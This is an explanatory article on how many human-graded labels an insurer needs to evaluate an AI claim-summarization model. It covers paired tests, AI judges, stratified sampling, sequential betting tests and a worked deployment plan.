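Claims that both models get right, or both get wrong, add nothing to b + c. Suppose the old model is right on 80% of claims and the new one on 85%, with only the new model right on 8% (b) and only the old one right on 3% (c). Detecting the difference with 80% power in a two-sided 5% test takes about 338 claims, each graded for both models. If each model is tested on a separate sample, it takes about 903 claims per model. If the models only accept or reject claims, the insurer needs to grade only the 37 or so of the 338 on which they disagree.

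*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) measured the benefit of testing both systems on the same inputs, using six sets of machine translations with human scores. Using separate inputs increased the variance by an average of 16% to 181%, depending on the data set. An automatic judge can further reduce the number of labels needed, by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between its score *differences* and the experts' differences. A judge that can tell easy claims from hard ones but not which of two summaries is better would therefore save few labels here. Gao and colleagues also found that the usual normal test for this method can give too many false positives in small samples.

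### What existing scores and AI judges can save

Scores on other tasks provide as much information as a fixed number of local labels, n₀. With the earlier figures of 80% average accuracy and a between-task spread of 10 points, n₀ is 15. Using these scores reduces the typical error from 8.7 to 6.5 points for an insurer with 20 labels of its own, but only from 1.73 to 1.71 points for one with 500.

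An auxiliary such as an AI judge instead reduces the number of labels needed by a percentage, multiplying it by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the auxiliary's correlation with the labels. A correlation of 0.4, the value for the judge of PRISM conversations, cuts 246 labels to about 207. A correlation of 0.61, the value for item difficulty with phi-4, cuts them to about 155. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) shows that the same factor applies to tests, so a correlation of 0.61 would cut the 368 labels needed to tell 85% from 80% to about 231.

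An insurer saves fewer labels when it has few ungraded summaries. At a correlation of 0.61, it would need 168 labels with 1,000 ungraded summaries and 190 with 300, according to a formula from Chen and colleagues. They also show how to calculate the correlation from a judge's error rates, which vendors are more likely to publish than the correlation itself.

Suppose a judge passes 95% of correct summaries and rejects 60% of wrong ones. If the model is 80% accurate, ρ² is 0.36, so using the judge reduces the number of labels needed by 36%. If the model is 99% accurate, the same judge reduces it by less than 6%, because most of its rejections are false alarms. If the labeled sample contains no failures, the insurer can't estimate the correlation ρ.

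Prior scores don't solve this problem either. If the insurer started with a Beta(199, 1) prior, which has a mean accuracy of 99.5%, it would need only 100 clean summaries, instead of 299, to conclude that the failure rate is below 1%. But it would be assuming the other 199. Benchmark scores can justify that assumption only if failures on benchmarks and claims have the same causes, and an unusual policy clause may not appear in any benchmark.

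Measuring a rare failure rate takes many runs, even when a computer does the grading. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) note that estimating a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error one-tenth of that rate takes about ten million runs. They made about 100,000 versions of each of several school mathematics problems by changing names and numbers, and found that failures were concentrated in certain versions. On one problem, about 82% of a small model's failures came from versions in which a particular fraction was 2/7. By sampling such versions more often and correcting with weights, they reduced the number of runs needed by a factor of up to 156. This method would be harder for the insurer to use, because it can't generate claims with known right answers as easily.

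### What raises the number

**Related claims.** Claims from the same accident or policyholder tend to succeed or fail together. If they come in groups of m and the correlation within a group is r, the insurer has to multiply the number of labels by the *design effect*,

1 + (m − 1)r.

With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the number of labels needed rises by a factor of 1.9, from 246 to 468. *AMEL* (2026), a study of bias in AI judges, had 8,387 observations on 63 items, which by the same formula gave only as much information as about 870 independent ones. The insurer can avoid most of the problem by sampling one claim per policyholder.

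Pilots can go wrong in the same way. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) describes a plan that included a calculation of how many pairs of results to collect but not how many separate tasks. The study ended up with 36 tasks. For one model, it measured an effect of 27.6 points but could reliably detect only effects of 34.9 points or more, so the result neither establishes an effect nor rules one out.

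**Repeated runs.** Running the model k times on each claim reduces only the part of the variance that comes from the model's own inconsistency. If p is the chance of success on a claim, the variance with n claims is

(variance of p between claims + average of p(1 − p)/k) / n.

Suppose 0.12 of the total variance of 0.16 is between claims and 0.04 is between runs on the same claim. With five runs per claim, the insurer needs 197 claims instead of 246, but it has to grade 985 summaries. Repeating runs makes sense when claims are scarce and grading takes little work.

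The benefit of collecting more answers per question varies a lot. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an example in which doing so reduced the smallest detectable difference from 13.2% to 7.5%. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) followed 27 independent attempts by AI models to improve the software around them. There, even unlimited repetition would have reduced the smallest detectable difference only from about 6.4 points to 5.9.

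**Grading errors.** Suppose the insurer's graders catch 90% of wrong summaries but also reject 5% of correct ones. The correction from the previous section divides by 0.90 − 0.05, which magnifies the sampling error. Estimating an accuracy of 80% within 5 points then takes 365 labels, even if the insurer knows the graders' error rates exactly. Under a plan that allows no failures, a model that wrote 299 correct summaries would almost certainly fail, because these graders would reject about 15 of them. A second expert therefore has to check every rejection.

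Estimating accuracy within 5 points on each of five kinds of claim takes 5 × 246, or 1,230, labels. Testing several kinds also makes it more likely that at least one will pass by luck. If the true failure rate is 5% on all five, and the insurer approves each kind that has no failures in 59 summaries, it has a 22% chance of wrongly approving at least one. Keeping that chance below 5% takes 90 summaries per kind.

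Each new version of the model needs new labels, so four versions a year at 246 labels each would take 984 labels. If the insurer only wants to know whether an update made the model worse, it can run both versions on the same claims and grade only those where the summaries differ in substance.

### Choosing which claims to grade

Stratified sampling divides the claims into groups before drawing the sample. Suppose an AI judge calls 70% of summaries safe and 30% doubtful, and that 92% of the safe ones and 52% of the doubtful ones are correct. Overall accuracy is then 80%. If the insurer takes 70% of its sample from the safe group and 30% from the doubtful one, neither group can be overrepresented by chance. If W is a group's share of all claims and A is its accuracy, the variance of the accuracy estimate is the sum of W × A(1 − A) over the groups, divided by the sample size n. That comes to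 0.126/n, compared with 0.16/n for a simple random sample, so 195 stratified labels give about the same precision as 246 random ones.

The insurer can reduce the number of labels further by taking more of them from the group where results vary more. *Neyman allocation* makes each group's number of labels proportional to W√(A(1 − A)). Here it puts 44% of the labels in the doubtful group and reduces the total to 178. The insurer then has to weight the results, as Pinterest does.

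Prediction-powered inference with the same judge would also need about 195 labels, because it uses the same information. Combining the two methods therefore gains little. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, using three collections of human preferences and 19 question-answering systems. They divided the answers into ten groups by an automatic score and sampled each group in proportion to its size. Without the groups, the mean squared error was 7% to 62% higher on the preference data and often about twice as high for the question-answering systems. With the groups, the best linear correction by the automatic score removed only another 1% to 5% of the error.

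Unequal allocation was riskier. When they used the automatic scores to predict where results would vary, the change in squared error for the 19 systems ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the method cut one group's labels from 25 to five because the judge's scores showed almost no uncertainty there, although people accepted only 77% of that group's answers. Using a pilot to adjust the allocation often helped with these systems, but ordinary 95% intervals then contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. They recommend starting with proportional sampling and a weighted average of the human grades.

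Other researchers have had more success choosing items actively. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a smaller model answer each question ten times and grouped the questions by how much the answers differed in meaning. This reduced the number of labels needed by an average of 22.9%, which would bring 246 labels down to about 190. Giving each question its own chance of selection did no better than random sampling, because the smaller model was sometimes confident where the larger one was not. All the questions had answers that a computer could check, so the reduction may differ for summaries.

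The largest gain comes from medical images. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) compares how common enlarged hearts were among patients over and under 40. Its method learns how the chance of labeling an image should depend on a classifier's uncertainty. Combined with the classifier's predictions, the labels chosen this way were as informative as nearly three times as many random labels.

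Some published savings figures leave out the cost of learning what to label. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) divides a budget between cheap predictors, expensive predictors and true labels, but first calibrates its method on a fully labeled sample that doesn't count towards the budget. An insurer has to pay for that sample too.

### Stopping when the evidence is clear

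*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an ordinary confidence interval's guarantee holds only at a sample size chosen in advance. Checking results as they come in and stopping once they look convincing therefore causes errors. For example, an insurer that stops as soon as its normal-approximation interval is narrow enough would stop after five correct summaries out of five, because that interval has no width.

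One solution is to treat the test as a series of bets. Suppose the insurer wants evidence that accuracy is above 80%. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1.125 after each correct summary and by 0.5 after each wrong one. If accuracy is exactly 80%, the average multiplier is

0.8 × 1.125 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.

If accuracy is lower, the average is below 1. So if accuracy is 80% or lower, the expected stake never exceeds 1 and, by Ville's inequality, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The insurer can therefore check the stake after every label and stop when it reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false approval. *CELEUS* (2026) uses the same kind of rule to evaluate language models.

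These multipliers are the ratios 0.9/0.8 and 0.1/0.2, which suit a model that is 90% accurate. Testing such a model takes a little over 80 labels on average, about the same as the fixed plan's 83, but the test can stop after 26 if all of those summaries are correct. If accuracy is 85%, the stake tends to shrink because the bets are too large. Practical methods therefore adjust the bets as labels arrive.

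Researchers have also developed *confidence sequences*, intervals that hold at every sample size at once, so an evaluator can stop testing once the interval is narrow enough. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) combines them with AI judges. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses Bayesian stopping rules instead, and warns that these rules can fail if the model changes during the evaluation or if earlier results influence which items are tested next.

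*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) describes a method that uses betting to decide whether an update improved accuracy, worsened it or left it within a tolerance. An AI judge predicts each outcome and helps choose what to label. In simulations with a tolerance of 5 points, the method needed 23 to 159 labels when the two versions gave the same final answer on 85% of prompts, and 128 to 1,535 when all the answers differed. Summaries are closer to the second case because two versions rarely word a summary identically.

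In these simulations, Neyman allocation needed on average 6.5 times as many labels as the paper's method. It rarely labels prompts on which the judge is confident, so each such label gets a large weight. A single label that contradicts the judge could then lose the whole stake, so every bet has to be small. Choosing prompts at random and using the judge only to correct the estimate took 1.16 times as many labels as the paper's method, so an insurer without a statistician could sample at random and would need few extra labels.

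### A worked plan

Suppose the insurer will save money if the model gets more than 75% of claim summaries right. Scores on other tasks predict 80%, with a between-task spread of 10 points. This gives the Beta(12, 3) prior from earlier, worth 15 labels, and a 72% chance that accuracy is above 75%. An expert takes 15 minutes to grade a summary, and the insurer can afford 75 hours, or 300 labels. It writes down the plan before grading anything:

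1. Draw 60 recent claims at random, at most one per policyholder, and grade the model's summaries.
2. Compare the result with the predicted 80% and update the prior.
3. Deploy the model if the updated chance that accuracy is above 75% is at least 95%. Reject it if the chance is at most 5%.
4. Otherwise, grade 240 more, and deploy only if the chance is then at least 95%.

The table shows three possible results of the pilot.

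| Correct summaries | Gap from prediction | Updated accuracy | Chance it is above 75% | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 of 60 | +10 points | 88% | Over 99% | Deploy |
| 46 of 60 | −3 points | 77% | 70% | Test more |
| 36 of 60 | −20 points | 64% | 2% | Reject |

Under this rule, 50 or more correct summaries lead to deployment and 37 or fewer lead to rejection. A 20-point gap would also suggest that claims are unlike the scored tasks, since the spread and the sampling error together typically produce a gap of about 11 points.

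The 95% figure depends on the prior. If the true accuracy were exactly 75%, the pilot alone would lead to deployment about 9% of the time, and the second look would increase that risk. An insurer that wants to keep this risk below 5% without relying on the prior can allow 2.5% for each look. It would then need 52 correct summaries out of 60 in the pilot, or 240 out of 300 in total. A model with 82% accuracy would have about an 84% chance of reaching 240.

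Suppose 46 of the 60 summaries in the pilot are correct. This is 3 points from the prediction, with a standard error of more than 5 points, so the prediction may well be right, but the insurer can't yet tell whether accuracy is above 75%. It grades 240 more summaries and finds 200 correct, which makes 246 out of 300. The updated accuracy estimate is 82%, with over a 99% chance that the true accuracy is above 75%. The result also passes the stricter rule, so the insurer deploys the model. If the result had stayed near 77%, the insurer would have stopped grading anyway, because telling 77% from 75% takes more than 2,800 labels.

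The experts also recorded whether each summary misstated the customer's coverage. If none of the 300 did, the insurer can be 95% confident that the rate of such errors is below 1%. A pilot with no such errors would have let it rule out only rates of about 5% or more, so an insurer that needs the 1% limit should grade all 300 even if the pilot goes well.
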